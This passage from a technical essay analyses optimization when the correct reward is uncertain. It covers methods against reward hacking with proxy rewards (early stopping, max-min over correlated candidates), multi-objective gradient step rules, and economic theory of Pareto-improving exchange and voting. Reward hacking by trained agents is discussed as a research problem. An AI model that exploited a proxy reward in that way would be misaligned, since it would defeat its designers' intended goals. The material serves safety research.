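Karwowski and colleagues also give a method without vetoes. It scores each policy by its reward under the least favorable candidate, and chooses the policy with the highest score. They show that this amounts to splitting the policy vector into a part along the proxy and a part perpendicular to it, and maximizing

(length along the proxy) − tan θ × (length perpendicular to it).

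The more the designer trusts the proxy, the smaller θ is and the weaker the penalty. Any local maximum of this score is also the global maximum, so the search cannot get stuck at a lower peak, and the starting policy doesn't affect the best score.

The two-target example shows how a max-min rule differs from unanimity. Minimizing the larger of the two losses leads to (5, 0), where both are 25. An optimizer at (2, 0) would move there, raising candidate 1's loss from 4 to 25. The unanimity constraint forbids that move because it doesn't allow any candidate's loss to rise. A max-min rule considers only the candidate that is currently worst off, and it needs a common scale to identify that candidate. Karwowski and colleagues provide one by giving every candidate reward the same norm.

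Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, developed a max-min method for larger problems. They start from a reference policy that already behaves acceptably. Their candidates are all the rewards that have a given correlation r with the proxy over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They also scale the candidates so that each gives the reference policy the same average reward and varies equally around it. For any new policy, they prove that the least favorable candidate gains

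r × a − √(1 − r²) × b

over the reference policy. Here a is the gain in the proxy, and b measures how much the agent's behavior has changed in ways that do not affect the proxy.

This is closely related to the early-stopping test. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so r corresponds to cos θ and √(1 − r²) to sin θ. The worst-case gain is positive exactly when

a / √(a² + b²) > sin θ,

which is the same test, applied to the whole change from the reference policy instead of to each step. Since the reference policy itself scores a gain of zero, the policy with the best worst case cannot leave any candidate below its starting level. In this version, then, max-min does protect what every candidate had at the start, although a candidate can still lose ground during training.

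The method also partly addresses Wentworth's objection. The correlation covers only what the reference policy visits, so the candidates can disagree without limit about everything else. If nobody farmed snakes under the reference policy, some candidate assigns snake farming an extremely low value, so a policy that includes it has an extremely low worst-case score.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring and training a language model on human feedback. It achieved better worst-case rewards than an earlier method that penalizes departures from the reference policy, and it stayed competitive on the true reward. They warn that a very broad set of candidates can make the agent overly cautious, which is also the risk of stopping early. To address this, they consider only rewards that are weighted sums of known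 features, such as speed and commuting time in the traffic task. That improved the worst case among such rewards, but performance declined when they evaluated the policy on features missing from training. With fewer candidates, the agent loses less reward to caution, but the set is more likely to omit the correct candidate. Choosing r raises the same difficulty, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to do it. They trained with several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose monitoring.

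### One satisfied candidate can block the rest

The minimum-norm rule (MGDA) follows the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients, so it stops wherever one candidate's gradient is zero. The other candidates may still be able to improve there without making any candidate worse, as at (0, 6) in the earlier example with the loss x².

Hu and Yu (2025), in *Leveraging Variable Sparsity to Refine Pareto Stationarity in Multi-Objective Optimization*, give an example with four adjustable variables and three losses:

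f1 = w0² + w1²

f2 = w0² + w2²

f3 = w0² + w3²

Setting every variable to zero minimizes all three losses and is the only Pareto-optimal point, but there are infinitely many Pareto stationary points. At (0, 0, 5, 7), for instance, the losses are 0, 25 and 49. Candidate 1's loss is already at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and the minimum-norm rule halts. Yet w2 affects only candidate 2 and w3 only candidate 3, so the optimizer could reduce both to zero without affecting candidate 1. A loop that checks the actual utilities under weak approval would accept those changes if something proposed them.

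An obvious remedy is to apply the minimum-norm rule to each variable separately, counting only the candidates that depend on that variable. This solves the first example, but Hu and Yu show that it can fail when several candidates share variables. Their second example has two losses:

f1 = (w1 − w2)² + w1²

f2 = (w1 − w2)² + w2²

At (3, 3) both losses are 9. Any change to w1 alone would raise f2, and any change to w2 alone would raise f1, so an optimizer that treats the variables separately is stuck. Moving both variables together to (2, 2) would lower both losses to 4. The ordinary minimum-norm rule reaches the optimum at (0, 0).

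Hu and Yu therefore work out which variables the optimizer can safely treat separately. Their procedure draws a graph that links each candidate to every variable it depends on. If the links form a closed loop, the variables in the loop have to move together, so the procedure merges them into one block. It repeats this until no loops remain. In the second example, each candidate is linked to both variables, so the links form a loop and w1 and w2 merge. The first example has no loops, so each variable stays in its own block.

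A point then satisfies refined Pareto stationarity if, within every block, some weighted average of the relevant candidates' gradients is zero. Every such point is also Pareto stationary in the ordinary sense, and every Pareto-optimal point satisfies the refined condition, so the refinement removes only stopping points that are not Pareto optimal. If each loss is strictly convex in the variables it depends on, as in both examples, the remaining points are all Pareto optimal.

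Hu and Yu tested the method on California house prices. Four parties fitted linear models to the same data, but each party's loss depended on only some of the features. In 18 of 20 trials, the block-by-block method improved on the points where the ordinary minimum-norm rule had stopped. But the method is useful only when each candidate depends on a few of the variables. In random problems with 100 candidates and 100 variables, every variable kept its own block when 1.5% of the possible links were present. At 7%, all the variables had merged into one block, which made the method the same as the ordinary rule.

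A candidate whose gradient is close to zero, but not yet zero, can also stall the others. *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Quinton and Rey, 2024) illustrates this with the losses x² and y², which share a minimum at the origin and never conflict. Suppose the optimizer starts at (5, 4), where the losses are 25 and 16. If the steps are small, the minimum-norm rule lowers both losses by nearly the same amount at each step. The second loss therefore approaches zero while the first is still close to 9, so the optimizer approaches (3, 0) and never reaches the origin. Its steps shrink along the way because the shortest vector in the hull is never longer than the smallest gradient.

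Quinton and Rey's own step rule, UPGrad, adjusts the gradients to remove conflicts and then averages them. From (5, 4) it moves straight toward the origin. Quinton and Rey prove that UPGrad's utilities approach the Pareto front if the losses are smooth and convex and some further technical conditions hold.

They also compared step rules on image classification, treating the loss on each training image as a separate candidate. One test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The researchers trained on only 1,024 images, in batches of 32, tuned the learning rate separately for each rule and averaged over eight runs. These were the accuracies on new images:

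| Step rule | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Minimum-norm rule | 32.9% |
| UPGrad | 48.1% |
| Plain average of the gradients | 47.7% |

The minimum-norm rule also did worse than the other two rules on each of the other five image collections. Quinton and Rey attribute this to its sensitivity to small gradients. If the network already classifies one image in a batch confidently, that image's gradient is close to zero, so the network learns little from the other 31.

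The result does not count against unanimity itself, because UPGrad also avoids directions that conflict with any gradient in the batch, and it did slightly better than the plain average, which ignores conflicts. Another rule that avoids conflicts, by taking the acceptable direction closest to the average gradient, scored 47.2%. The test was small, and each image could veto only steps taken with its own batch, but it suggests that a satisfied candidate can seriously harm training if the step rule lets it control the step size.

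### When the optimizer makes only one kind of proposal

Adding a veto to an ordinary optimizer is easy, but the result can halt far from the Pareto front. In this design, the optimizer maximizes the average of the candidate utilities, and a separate check blocks any step that would lower one of them.

In the two-target example, the average of the gradients always points toward (5, 0), the midpoint between the targets. An optimizer that starts at (2, 6) and takes small steps travels in a straight line toward that point. Both losses fall until it reaches (4, 2), where they are 20 and 40. Beyond (4, 2), the line leads away from candidate 1's target. A further step to (4.1, 1.8) would raise f1 to 20.05, so candidate 1 rules it out. The optimizer tries no other direction, so it halts.

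The point (4, 2) is neither on the front nor Pareto stationary. The two gradients are 135 degrees apart, so the common improving directions fill a wedge 45 degrees wide. The descent direction of the average gradient lies on the edge of this wedge. If the optimizer moved straight down instead, it would reach (4, 0), with losses of 16 and 36.

Different weights rarely help. With fixed weights, the optimizer moves straight toward a point on the segment between the targets. From (2, 6), only weights of 0.8 and 0.2 get it to the segment, because they aim it straight down at (2, 0). If it aims to the right of (2, 0), it stops short because going further would lower candidate 1's utility. If it aims to the left, it stops short because going further would lower candidate 2's.

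When a proposed move is rejected, the optimizer should look for another instead of stopping. It can switch to the shortest vector in the convex hull, which here points straight down. The length of this vector, γ, is 4 at (4, 2), which confirms that the optimizer stopped too early.

Karwowski and colleagues' early stopping also combines a fixed proposal with a veto, since the agent always follows the proxy. With exact steepest ascent, it avoids stopping too early because the candidates surround the proxy evenly, at angles of up to θ on every side. The available direction with the greatest proxy gain is therefore also the one most likely to satisfy them all. But exact steepest ascent required too much computation for their experiments, which used two training methods that approximate it. On an approximate path, the next step can fail the test while another direction would still pass. Part of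 the 10% to 44% loss may therefore come from stopping too early rather than from the caution that unanimity requires.

### Traps that small changes cannot escape

Even an optimizer that tries every small step can miss an improvement that requires a large one. Suppose two parties are negotiating a contract. Adding clause A alone would lower each party's utility by 1 unit, and so would adding clause B alone, but adding both would raise each party's utility by 3 units. If a mediator proposes one clause at a time and each party accepts only improvements, they will add neither clause and miss the 3-unit gain.

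In *Negotiating Complex Contracts* (2003), Klein, Faratin and colleagues simulated this problem on a larger scale. Their contracts had 100 possible clauses, each either present or absent, giving about 10³⁰ possible contracts. Two software agents each assigned a random value between −1 and 1 to every pair of clauses, and an agent's utility was the sum of its values for the pairs present in the contract. The mediator followed the voting protocol that the Wi-Fi study later borrowed, changing one random clause at a time.

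The simulation used two types of agent, hill-climbers and annealers. Hill-climbers accepted only changes that raised their own utility, so a pair of them applied the unanimity constraint with strict approval. Annealers also accepted a loss of size L with probability e^(−L/T), where T is a "temperature" that fell during the negotiation. They accepted a loss equal to T about 37% of the time. By the end, T was so low that annealers behaved almost exactly like hill-climbers.

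The table shows the total utility as a share of the best possible total, and each agent's utility as a share of the most it could have achieved:

| Agents | Total utility | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hill-climbers | 86% | 73% | 74% |
| Two annealers | 98% | 84% | 84% |
| Agent 1 hill-climbs, agent 2 anneals | 86% | 99% | 51% |

Because they insisted on an improvement at every step, two hill-climbers each did about ten percentage points worse than two annealers did. In one typical negotiation, the mediator found only two contracts that both hill-climbers accepted as improvements. Most of the loss came from interactions between clauses. When each clause's value did not depend on the others, hill-climbers reached 98% of the best total.

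Annealers, which accept temporary losses, needed about 800 proposals to settle, while hill-climbers needed about 100. Choosing between the two strategies is also a prisoner's dilemma. An agent gains more by hill-climbing whatever the other agent does, but both end up worse off if they both hill-climb than if they both anneal. An annealer paired with a hill-climber makes concessions early and finishes with only 51%.

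Klein and colleagues solved the dilemma by letting the mediator do the annealing. The agents remain hill-climbers, but they mark each vote as strong or weak. The mediator lets a strong acceptance override a weak rejection, and early in the negotiation it sometimes continues from a contract that the agents rejected. When the agents voted honestly, they reached about 99% of the best total. An agent that exaggerated its votes could get 93% while an honest partner got 66%. To discourage this, Klein and colleagues limited how many more contested votes one agent could win than the other. Honest agents then did better than exaggerators, and two honest agents still reached 98% of the best total.

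Candidate utilities are functions and can't exaggerate or exploit one another, so a designer can apply annealing to all of them without creating this dilemma. But the designer then gives up the guarantee that no accepted move lowers the correct utility. In a simulation, temporary losses do no harm if the designer compares the final result with the starting point before putting anything into practice, but in a live system such as a power grid, they have real effects while they last.

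Another remedy is to make larger proposals, chosen by how the issues interact. The mediator in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* has a graph that links issues whose values depend on each other. The mediator finds a small set of interface issues whose removal would split the graph into separate parts. For every setting of those issues, it then finds the best choice within each part. With 30 yes-or-no issues, of which 5 are interface issues and the rest form five parts of 5 issues each, this takes 2⁵ × 5 × 2⁵ = 5,120 evaluations, compared with about a billion to check every contract. The saving disappears if nearly every issue interacts with every other, because no small set of interface issues would then split the graph.

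This search maximizes the sum of the agents' utilities. Any Pareto improvement would raise that sum, so the search ends at a Pareto-optimal contract. But the contract with the highest sum can leave one agent worse off than at the start. To keep the unanimity constraint, the designer would have to exclude such contracts from the search.

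## How the starting point limits the endpoint

Under the unanimity constraint, no accepted move lowers any candidate utility, so no sequence of accepted moves can leave one below its starting value. This holds under strict and weak approval, for every step rule, and for steps of any size. The reachable range is therefore the part of the Pareto front where every candidate utility is at least as high as it was at the starting point.

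In the two-target example, each floor sets a maximum distance from a target. The losses at (2, 6) are 40 and 100, so the endpoint can be at most √40 = 6.32 from a and at most √100 = 10 from b. On the segment between the targets, that leaves t from 0 to 6.32. Other starts give other ranges:

| Start | Losses at the start | Reachable range of t |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 5 and 65 | 1.94 to 2.24 |
| (2, 6) | 40 and 100 | 0 to 6.32 |
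| (8, 6) | 100 and 40 | 3.68 to 10 |
| (2, 12) | 148 and 208 | 0 to 10 |

A better start raises the utility floors and leaves fewer possible endpoints, so a start close to the front almost determines where the optimizer stops. From (2, 12), however, the optimizer could stop anywhere on the segment, because both candidates start with a higher loss than they would have at any point on it.

The starts (2, 6) and (8, 6) are mirror images, and they favor opposite candidates. From (2, 6), candidate 1's final loss cannot exceed 40, and candidate 2's cannot fall below (10 − 6.32)² = 13.5. From (8, 6), these limits are swapped. If candidate 2 is the correct one, the true loss will therefore end between 13.5 and 100 from the first start, and between 0 and 40 from the second. The favored candidate need not finish with the lower loss, since an optimizer from (2, 6) could stop at t = 6 with losses of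 36 and 16. But its loss cannot rise above its starting value, which limits how far the other candidate's loss can fall. Whether the status quo deserves this protection is a value judgment.

The floors also rise with each step, because every accepted point becomes the new start. After one step from (2, 6) to (2, 5), the range of possible endpoints shrinks from 0–6.32 to 0.57–5.39. When the optimizer reaches the segment, the range is a single point.

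### Two traders and the contract curve

Francis Edgeworth analyzed the same structure in barter in 1881. According to HET Website's *Indeterminacy of Contract*, his work was neglected until Martin Shubik revived it in 1959 as the theory of the core, the set of outcomes that no group of traders could improve on by dealing only among themselves. With two traders, the core is exactly the range of endpoints they can reach from their starting point.

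Suppose two traders share 10 apples and 10 loaves, and each trader's utility is the number of apples they hold multiplied by the number of loaves. Trader 1 starts with 8 apples and 2 loaves, and trader 2 starts with 2 apples and 8 loaves, so both have a utility of 16. Economists call these initial holdings the endowment. A division is Pareto optimal here when each trader holds as many loaves as apples. These divisions form the contract curve, which is the Pareto front of the exchange. If trader 1 has t of each good, the utilities are t² and (10 − t)². Neither trader accepts a utility below 16, so trader 1 accepts only t ≥ 4 and trader 2 only t ≤ 6. The endowment therefore limits them to the part of the curve between t = 4 and t = 6.

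If trader 1 starts with 9 apples and 4 loaves, trader 1 has a utility of 36 and trader 2 has a utility of 6. Trader 1 then ends with between 6 and 7.55 units of each good, which is at least six tenths of everything. Fair trading would not change this. *Equity in Exchange Economies* (Thomson, 1980) notes that when an initial allocation favors some agents, the results of equitable trading will generally reflect it.

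A point on the front can therefore be out of reach even from a start that is far from optimal. *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* available on Econlib, warns that readers often confuse using Pareto's criterion to classify situations with using it to classify changes. Going from a wasteful situation to an efficient one is not a Pareto improvement if somebody loses by it. For example, Trader 1 would lose by going from 9 apples and 4 loaves to 5 of each, although the new division is efficient and the old one isn't.

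The first trade can narrow the range a great deal. These are three trades that both traders would accept from the original endowment of 8 apples and 2 loaves:

| Trader 1 gives | Trader 1 gets | Utilities afterward | Remaining range of t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 apples | 1 loaf | 18 and 28 | 4.24 to 4.71 |
| 2 apples | 2 loaves | 24 and 24 | 4.90 to 5.10 |
| 1 apple | 2 loaves | 28 and 18 | 5.29 to 5.76 |

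The three ranges don't overlap, so the first trade alone rules out every endpoint that the other two would have allowed. In *On the stability of Edgeworth's barter process* (1989, first published in 1962), Uzawa credits Edgeworth with showing graphically that the endpoint of barter depends on the path as well as on the initial holdings. Uzawa contrasts this with Léon Walras's process, in which nobody trades until the provisional prices balance supply and demand, and the initial holdings alone determine the outcome. In the example, the endpoint of Walras's process still depends on the start. It is t = 5 from the first endowment and t = 6.5 from the second.

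Uzawa studied whether barter among many traders comes to rest, a question that Edgeworth's diagram did not settle and that an earlier general model by Leonid Hurwicz had left open.

### Gradual exchange with and without a veto

Later economists described exchange as a continuous flow of goods and asked where it ends. In *Commodity exchanges as gradient processes*, d'Aspremont and Tulkens (1980) isolate the effect of the veto by comparing three processes under the same assumptions, chiefly that utilities are smooth and strictly concave (the utility equivalent of strictly convex losses). They prove that each process converges to a Pareto-optimal allocation from every start.

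In the first process, which has no veto, a planner gives each trader a fixed weight and moves goods in the direction that raises the weighted sum of utilities fastest, while keeping the total amount of each good constant. The process always ends at the maximum of that sum, so the endpoint does not depend on the start. In the example with apples and loaves, taking the logarithm of each trader's utility makes it strictly concave without changing the trader's preferences. With these logarithmic utilities and equal weights, each trader ends with 5 apples and 5 loaves from any endowment. From the richer endowment, trader 1's utility on the original scale falls from 36 to 25.

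The second process, which d'Aspremont and Tulkens take from Edmond Malinvaud, differs only in the weights. It rescales every trader's gradient to length 1 at each moment. Let vi be trader i's rescaled gradient. Trader i's holdings then change by vi minus the average of all the traders' rescaled gradients, and subtracting the average keeps the totals constant. Trader i's utility rises at a rate proportional to

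vi · (vi − average of the vj) = 1 − average of (vi · vj).

The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is at most 1, so this rate is never negative. It is zero for everyone only when all the rescaled gradients are equal, which is the condition for a Pareto-optimal allocation. The change of weights therefore protects every trader as a veto would, and the endpoint can't leave any trader worse off than at the start.

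In the third process, called MDP after Malinvaud, Drèze and de la Vallée Poussin, traders report how much of one chosen good they would give up for a little more of each other good. Trader 1, who has 8 apples and 2 loaves, would give up to 4 apples per loaf for slightly more bread. Trader 2 would accept a quarter of an apple per loaf. Moving loaves to trader 1 therefore creates a surplus of 3.75 apples per loaf at first. The process compensates each trader so that nobody loses, then divides the surplus in proportions the planner has set. If trader 1 receives all of it, trader 2's utility stays at 16 and the process ends at t = 6. If trader 2 receives all of it, the process ends at t = 4.

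Other divisions of the surplus lead to endpoints in between. Laffont and Maskin (1983), in *A Characterization of Strongly Locally Incentive Compatible Planning Procedures with Public Goods*, report Paul Champsaur's 1976 theorem that, in economies with public goods, every Pareto optimum at least as good as the start for everyone is the limit of some MDP process. A planner can therefore reach any of these optima, but no others. D'Aspremont and Tulkens write that protecting every agent makes a plan easier to accept but "reduces the distributional choices available to the planning authority". Malinvaud's process leaves the planner no choice, because it determines the direction completely.

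*Accessibility of Pareto Optima* (Cornet, 2026) gives sufficient conditions for the same conclusion in a more general setting that covers both barter and planning with public goods. Under those conditions, every Pareto optimum that everyone likes at least as much as the starting point can be reached from there by a process that never lowers anyone's utility.

The optimizer may have to take an indirect route to a point within its range. In the two-target example, (6, 0) is within the range from (2, 6), but an optimizer taking small steps along the straight line between them would stop partway. Candidate 1's loss would fall from 40 to about 25 and then have to rise to 36, which candidate 1 would veto. Under weak approval, the optimizer can instead move straight toward a until it is 6 away, which lowers both losses. It can then follow the circle of radius 6 around a down to (6, 0), which keeps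 candidate 1's loss at 36 and lowers candidate 2's from about 98 to 16. The route matters because the optimizer cannot undo any reduction it has made in a candidate's loss.

When the optimizer starts near the front, neither a slightly different start nor a different step rule can move the endpoint far, as the narrow range from (2, 1) illustrates. *On the stability of dynamic processes in economic theory* (d'Aspremont and Drèze, 1979) proves the underlying theorem for any process in which no utility ever falls, provided that the utilities are continuous and the set of outcomes is closed and bounded. If such a process starts close enough to a Pareto-optimal point, it stays close to the set of points that are as good as that one for everybody. That set is a single point when preferences are strictly convex and the set of possible outcomes is convex. The theorem covers Edgeworth's process, in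 Uzawa's formulation.

### When small steps cannot reach the whole range

In nonconvex problems, an optimizer that takes small steps may be unable to get to part of the reachable range. Suppose both candidates in the two-target example assign disastrously low utility to the strip between x = 4.9 and x = 5.1 with y between −8 and 8. An optimizer that starts at (2, 6) and takes steps too small to cross the strip would have to go around it, which would take it more than 9 from a, and candidate 1 allows at most 6.32. It can therefore get only to t = 4.9. The stretch from 5.1 to 6.32 is still in the reachable range, and both candidates would approve a direct jump to (6, 0), but no series of small steps leads there. An optimizer starting at (8, 6) is likewise confined to the other side. The two starts share the endpoints from 3.68 to 6.32 when there is no strip, but with the strip in place, small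 steps can't take both to the same endpoint.

Smale (1975), in *Global Analysis and Economics*, studied this kind of separation for smooth utilities. Smale follows continuous paths along which every utility rises and defines the set of stationary points that such paths can reach from a given start. In an economy, these paths correspond to sequences of very small trades. Smale illustrates this first with the two-target example, where every complete path ends on the segment, and then with two traders who have ordinary convex preferences, where every path ends on the contract curve.

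In the third illustration, one trader's preferences are no longer convex. The stationary set has two separate pieces, a curve and a closed loop. From some starts, the points that small trades can reach also form two separate pieces, so early trades can determine which piece the traders end up on. Some of the points where they may settle are not Pareto optimal, and only a large trade would improve on them. Lovison, who builds on Smale's framework, describes the same difficulty as several local Pareto fronts lying on top of one another.

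Smale calls a stationary point stable if every path that starts near it and runs to a stationary point ends near it. In one example, the possible outcomes are the points on the surface of a sphere, and the two utilities are a point's first and second coordinates. The Pareto front is the quarter of the equator where both coordinates are zero or positive. The opposite quarter, where both are zero or negative, is also stationary, but its points are unstable. An optimizer that started exactly there would halt at one of the worst outcomes on the sphere, while one that started slightly to the north could climb to the front. For a bounded space without edges, and under technical conditions that include having at least as many dimensions as utilities, Smale states that at least one stable stationary point can be reached from every start that isn't itself stationary. That stable point may be only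 a local optimum.

Even finding out whether a given start leads to the front can be hard. *Reachable Globally Pareto-Efficient Allocations on Trees Are NP-Complete* (2026) considers agents in a tree-shaped network who swap objects with their neighbors only when both gain. Deciding whether such swaps can reach a Pareto-optimal allocation is NP-complete, so no known method answers it quickly in every case. It is easy to decide whether they can reach one fully specified allocation. The difficulty comes from the number of allocations a designer would have to try. The result concerns discrete swaps on a network, so it doesn't show that smooth problems with a few candidates are equally hard.

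### Voting from a status quo

Committees that require unanimity also have a starting point, and researchers have compared how well committees do under different voting rules. In *A Nonequilibrium Analysis of Unanimity Rule, Majority Rule, and Pareto*, Dougherty and Edward (2005) use a spatial voting model in which the options lie on a line and each voter prefers options nearer to their ideal point. Most earlier work asked where strategic voters would finally settle, and usually favored unanimity. Dougherty and Edward instead drop the assumption that people choose their proposals rationally. They find that majority rule is almost always better than unanimity rule at selecting Pareto-optimal options when proposals are random, and at least as good when voters propose their own ideal points.

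The range of proposals that can pass helps explain both results. Suppose three voters have ideal points at 0, 5 and 10, and the status quo is 12. Every option from 0 to 10 is Pareto optimal. Under unanimity, a proposal must be closer than the status quo to all three ideal points, and the voter at 10 accepts only proposals between 8 and 12. Under majority rule, the voter at 5 decides, and accepts anything between −2 and 12. If proposals are drawn uniformly at random from −20 to 20, then under unanimity the first one has a 5% chance of passing and being Pareto optimal, compared with 25% under majority rule.

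Under unanimity, partial progress makes the Pareto-optimal set harder to reach. Once the status quo has moved to 10.5, the voter at 10 accepts only proposals between 9.5 and 10.5, and the chance of entering the set in the next round falls to 1.25%, while under majority rule it is still 25%. If the voters propose their own ideal points instead, any of the three proposals passes by majority, but a committee that requires unanimity has to wait until the voter at 10 gets to propose.

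Dougherty and Edward (2012), in *Voting for Pareto optimality*, extended the comparison to options in a plane, with a fixed number of voting rounds and random, sincere or strategic proposals. Dougherty, Pitts and colleagues (2014), in *An experimental study of the efficiency of unanimity rule and majority rule*, then ran two-dimensional laboratory experiments and found that groups entered the Pareto-optimal set sooner under majority rule and left it at the same rate under both rules. The equal exit rate is the more surprising result, since people who vote for their own interests would never unanimously agree to leave the set.

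These results apply to the acceptance loop when its proposals are random and its time is limited. An optimizer that computes a common improving direction avoids most of the delay because it doesn't have to wait for a random proposal that every candidate accepts. Replacing the veto with a majority vote among the candidates would also remove the floors. Buchanan and Tullock's chapter gives an example of the harm this can do. Three people each hold a third of a group's wealth, and repairing their roads would return only five sixths of the money spent. Two of them can still vote to tax away all the wealth and repair only their own roads. They end up with 5/12 each, the third person has nothing, and the group has lost a sixth of its wealth. In the same way, a majority of wrong candidates could approve moves that lower the correct utility.

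### Initialization in machine learning

A neural network's starting point is the initial setting of its parameters, often chosen at random. Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019) ran the minimum-norm rule ten times on a small artificial problem with two conflicting losses in *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*. All the runs ended in the middle part of the Pareto front, so running the method again from a new start gave users little choice of trade-offs. Ye and Liu (2021) wrote in *Pareto Navigation Gradient Descent* that a key disadvantage of the method is that its endpoint depends on the initialization and other settings in a complicated way, which makes it hard to steer toward a point with particular properties.

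The floors probably explain little of this. An untrained network does badly on every task, like the start at (2, 12), so almost the whole front is at least as good as its starting point. The initialization matters there because it determines the gradients along the optimizer's path. Fine-tuning a network that already does well is closer to starting at (2, 1), where the floors leave very little room.

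Lin and colleagues address this by choosing the starting point deliberately. They divide the space of possible losses into sectors, each representing a different balance between the tasks. For each sector, their method first adjusts the network's parameters until the losses are in or near that sector, without requiring any loss to fall. It then looks for steps that lower every loss, with added constraints that keep the losses in the sector. On the same artificial problem, ten runs produced endpoints spread widely over the front.

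Ye and Liu steer the optimizer after it starts. The user supplies an extra criterion, such as closeness to a preferred set of losses. While the optimizer is far from stationary, it takes the direction that best serves this criterion among those that lower every loss at a required rate. Once γ, the length of the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients, is small enough, the method drops that requirement and follows the extra criterion alone. It restores the requirement if γ grows too large again.

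Ye and Liu's method gives the user control by lifting the candidates' veto near the front. In the two-target example, an optimizer that starts at (2, 6) with a criterion favoring (8, 0) would first approach the segment somewhere in the reachable range, then move along it to t = 8, where candidate 1's loss is 64, up from 40 at the start. Ye and Liu guarantee that after the optimizer first gets close to stationarity, its losses stay at least as good as those of some nearly stationary point, but that point may be worse than the start for some candidates.

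More recent convergence results, such as the theorem of Hu and colleagues, have not removed the dependence on the start.

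## How the step rule picks the endpoint

Two optimizers can start at the same point, obey the same unanimity constraint and still stop in different places. From (2, 6) in the two-target example, the constraint allows a wide wedge of directions, and a step rule chooses one. Four well-known rules never move against any candidate's gradient, so to first order they all give every candidate a veto. With suitably scaled steps, they also all meet the conditions of Hu and colleagues' convergence theorem. None of them singles out a candidate. But from (2, 6), one rule cuts candidate 1's loss from 40 to 4, while another cuts it only to 20.

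### The four rules

Each rule uses only the gradients g1, ..., gm at the current point. Candidate i's gain from a direction d is the dot product d · gi.

The minimum-norm rule follows the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients, which makes the smallest gain among the candidates as large as possible. It therefore favors the candidate that would gain least from the step, which may not be the one with the highest loss.

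The Nash rule maximizes the product of the gains,

(d · g1) × (d · g2) × ... × (d · gm),

among steps of a given length that help everyone. It comes from *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (2022), in which Navon and colleagues treat each training task as a player bargaining over the direction of the next step. Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the gains. At the maximum, d is proportional to the sum of the gradients, each divided by its own candidate's gain. A candidate that gains little therefore gets a large weight.

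DualProj follows the plain average of the gradients if doing so lowers no utility. Otherwise, among the directions that lower no utility, it follows the one closest to the average. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) projected gradients this way to limit how much a network forgets when it learns tasks in sequence. Quinton and Rey turned the idea into a general step rule and named it DualProj.

UPGrad, Quinton and Rey's own rule, does the same two operations in the opposite order. It projects each gradient onto the set of allowed directions, then averages the results. With two conflicting gradients, projecting g1 means removing its component along g2, which leaves

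g1 − (g1 · g2 / |g2|²) g2.

At (2, 6) the gradients do not conflict, so both UPGrad and DualProj simply follow the average. These are the gains per unit of distance there:

| Rule | Direction | Candidate 1's gain | Candidate 2's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm | (0, −1) | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Nash | (0.30, −0.95) | 10.3 | 16.2 |
| UPGrad and DualProj | (0.45, −0.89) | 8.9 | 17.9 |

The minimum-norm direction maximizes the smallest gain among the utilities, the Nash direction maximizes the product of their gains, and the average gradient maximizes the sum.

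Hu and colleagues show that these three standards are settings of a single dial. They score a direction by the power mean of its gains,

((gain1^p + ... + gainm^p) / m)^(1/p),

minus half the squared length of d. Setting p = 1 gives the plain average of the gradients, which can override a veto. As p approaches 0 the result is the Nash rule, and as p goes to minus infinity it is the minimum-norm rule. Lowering p puts more weight on the candidate that gains least. Nothing in the unanimity constraint determines p.

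### Following each rule to the segment

If the optimizer takes very small steps, its path is nearly a smooth curve, and each step rule keeps some quantity constant along that curve. That quantity determines where the path meets the segment between the targets.

The minimum-norm rule steps opposite the shortest vector in the hull of the two gradients. Unless that vector is one of the gradients, it is perpendicular to the line joining their tips, so it has the same dot product with both. Both losses therefore fall at the same rate, and f1 − f2 stays at its starting value of 40 − 100 = −60. On the segment, f1 − f2 = t² − (10 − t)² = 20t − 100, which equals −60 at t = 2. The optimizer moves straight down to that point, where the losses are 4 and 64.

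**Nash.** Let r1 and r2 be the distances to the two targets. The gradients point straight at the targets and have lengths 2r1 and 2r2. For a step of length 1 at angles α and β to the two gradients, the product of the gains is

4 r1 r2 cos α cos β.

The direction affects only the two cosines. For a direction between the gradients, α and β add up to the angle between them, so the product is largest when α = β. The optimizer therefore always moves along the bisector and approaches both targets at the same speed, so r1 − r2 stays at √40 − 10 = −3.68. On the segment, r1 − r2 = 2t − 10, so the path ends at t = 3.16, with losses of 10 and 46.8.

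**UPGrad.** The average gradient points toward the midpoint (5, 0), and the optimizer follows it until the two gradients are 90 degrees apart. This happens on the circle that has the segment as its diameter, which the path crosses at (2.76, 4.47) with losses of 27.6 and 72.4. Beyond that, UPGrad has to project. The projected version of g2 is perpendicular to g1, so it contributes nothing to candidate 1's gain, which comes entirely from the projected version of g1. If θ is the angle between the gradients, the two gains are

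½ |g1|² sin² θ and ½ |g2|² sin² θ.

In this example |g1|² is 4f1 and |g2|² is 4f2, so both losses fall by the same percentage and f1/f2 stays at 0.382. On the segment, t/(10 − t) must equal √0.382 = 0.618, which gives t = 3.82 and losses of 14.6 and 38.2.

**DualProj.** This rule continues along the straight line past (2.76, 4.47), because following the average gradient can still raise both utilities after the gradients begin to conflict. At (4, 2), candidate 1's veto stops an optimizer that can propose only the average gradient. DualProj instead removes the component that would lower candidate 1's utility and slides along the circle of radius √20 around a. Candidate 1's loss stays at 20 while candidate 2's falls from 40 to 30.6, and the path ends at t = 4.47.

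| Rule | What stays constant | Endpoint t | f1 (from 40) | f2 (from 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm | f1 − f2 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 64.0 |
| Nash | r1 − r2 | 3.16 | 10.0 | 46.8 |
| UPGrad | f1/f2, after (2.76, 4.47) | 3.82 | 14.6 | 38.2 |
| DualProj | f1, after (4, 2) | 4.47 | 20.0 | 30.6 |

All four endpoints are Pareto optimal and better than the start for both candidates. The designer should prefer the minimum-norm rule if candidate 1 is correct and DualProj if candidate 2 is correct, but does not know which one is.

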